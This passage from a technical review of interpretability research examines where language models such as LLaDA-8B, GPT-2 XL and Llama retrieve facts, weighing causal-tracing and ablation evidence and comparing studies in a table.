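Some apparent late retrieval comes from how it is measured. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applies causal tracing to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words and, like BERT, has no causal mask. The researchers hid the subject, then measured the fraction of the answer's lost probability that returned when they restored the state at the subject's tokens.

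Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time produced one peak in the effect at layers 0–8 and another at layers 18–25. MLPs dominated both. When the researchers examined one layer at a time, no MLP in either range had an effect above about 0.03. The study concludes that the later peak is a sum of many small contributions and not a second site where the model retrieves facts. Ten effects of 0.03 add up to 0.3, which looks like a retrieval site on a graph even if no layer does anything distinctive.

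By itself, this argument would count equally against the early peak, whose MLPs were just as weak individually, but other tests separate the two. Restoring only the MLP outputs in layers 0–8 recovered 0.92 of the lost probability, while restoring those in layers 18–25 recovered 0.21. Restoring the complete state in the early layers recovered 0.95, but only 0.02 if the researchers held the later states at their corrupted values. Restoring the later states worked fully even with the early ones corrupted. The researchers infer that the early layers retrieve the fact and the later layers carry it forward. Holding the later states corrupted supports only the second claim, because it would block any information that had to pass through those layers, wherever the model had retrieved it.

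The same caution applies to Meng and colleagues' causal traces and Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts, which also acted on windows of layers. A peak in such an experiment shows that a group of layers matters jointly, not that the model looks up the fact there. The late peak in LLaDA was also at the subject's tokens, so it isn't direct evidence about MLPs at the position where the model predicts the answer.

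More recently, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, set the MLP outputs in a span of neighbouring layers to zero and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. The fall was greatest for layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. They didn't separate the subject's position from the final one, and the peak in Qwen was diffuse, so these spans may also combine many small effects. The measure spiked more often on invented facts than on true ones, so the layers contribute to confident wrong answers as well as to correct recall.

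LLaDA also shows that recall can happen early and still depend on the relation. At layer 0, the subject's tokens attend to the words that express the relation, and letting them attend only to those words preserved 84% of that layer's attention effect. The MLPs in layers 1–8 then process a state that contains both the subject and the relation. In a separate test, the researchers used the subject's state to pick the matching statement from four about the same subject, each with a different relation. Removing the information that the subject's tokens had taken from the relation's words reduced accuracy to chance, but the state still identified the subject every time.

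In this model, most recall probably happens after the relation is known, but at the subject and in the first quarter of the network. GPT-type models could do the same when the relation comes first in the sentence. But in Agarwal's relation-transfer results, a subject processed under one relation could still supply the answer for another, which suggests that these models don't rely on knowing the relation first.

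### The estimates side by side

The main results can't be converted to a common scale, because they differ in the facts they cover and in what they measure:

| Study | Model | Type of fact | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Pretraining facts | Prompts in which an update at the final position ranks the answer first | Attention 68%, MLPs 31% |
| Agarwal | Four models, 3–8 billion parameters | Pretraining facts and word forms | Layer at which the final state controls the answer | Relation 10–16 layers before subject |
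| Nief and colleagues | Gemma 2B | New facts from fine-tuning | Top-five accuracy with fine-tuned weights only at the last token | 53% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Three LLaVA models | Pretraining facts about pictured subjects | Wrong answers corrected by early MLP outputs from the text model | 35%, against 16% at random positions |
| *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA-8B | Pretraining facts | Lost probability recovered by MLP outputs at the subject | Layers 0–8: 92%; layers 18–25: 21% |
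| Ryu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | Pretraining facts | Layers whose MLPs matter most when set to zero | 12–18, 12–18 and 20–26 |

The percentages overlap, so they aren't shares of a single total. In GPT-2 XL, attention and MLPs often extract the answer on the same prompt, and the two pathways in fine-tuned models overlap in the same way. If either pathway can supply a fact alone, the model recalls it by both, so there is no single fraction of recall that happens late. A researcher could instead measure how many facts a model loses when only one pathway is available. Nief and colleagues come close to measuring this for newly learned facts, and the result differs greatly between Gemma and GPT-2 XL.

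The type of fact probably explains much of the rest. But none of these studies measured both pretraining facts and newly learned ones in the same model with the same method, so it is unclear whether pretraining moves facts towards the subject's position or the methods detect different parts of one mechanism.

Word order may matter too. A model may retrieve different amounts at the subject in "Canada's capital is" and "The capital of Canada is", and most experiments on GPT-type models mix the two orders or use only one. If the amounts do differ, part of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of sentences. Running the grafting experiment on the same facts in both orders would show how large that part is.
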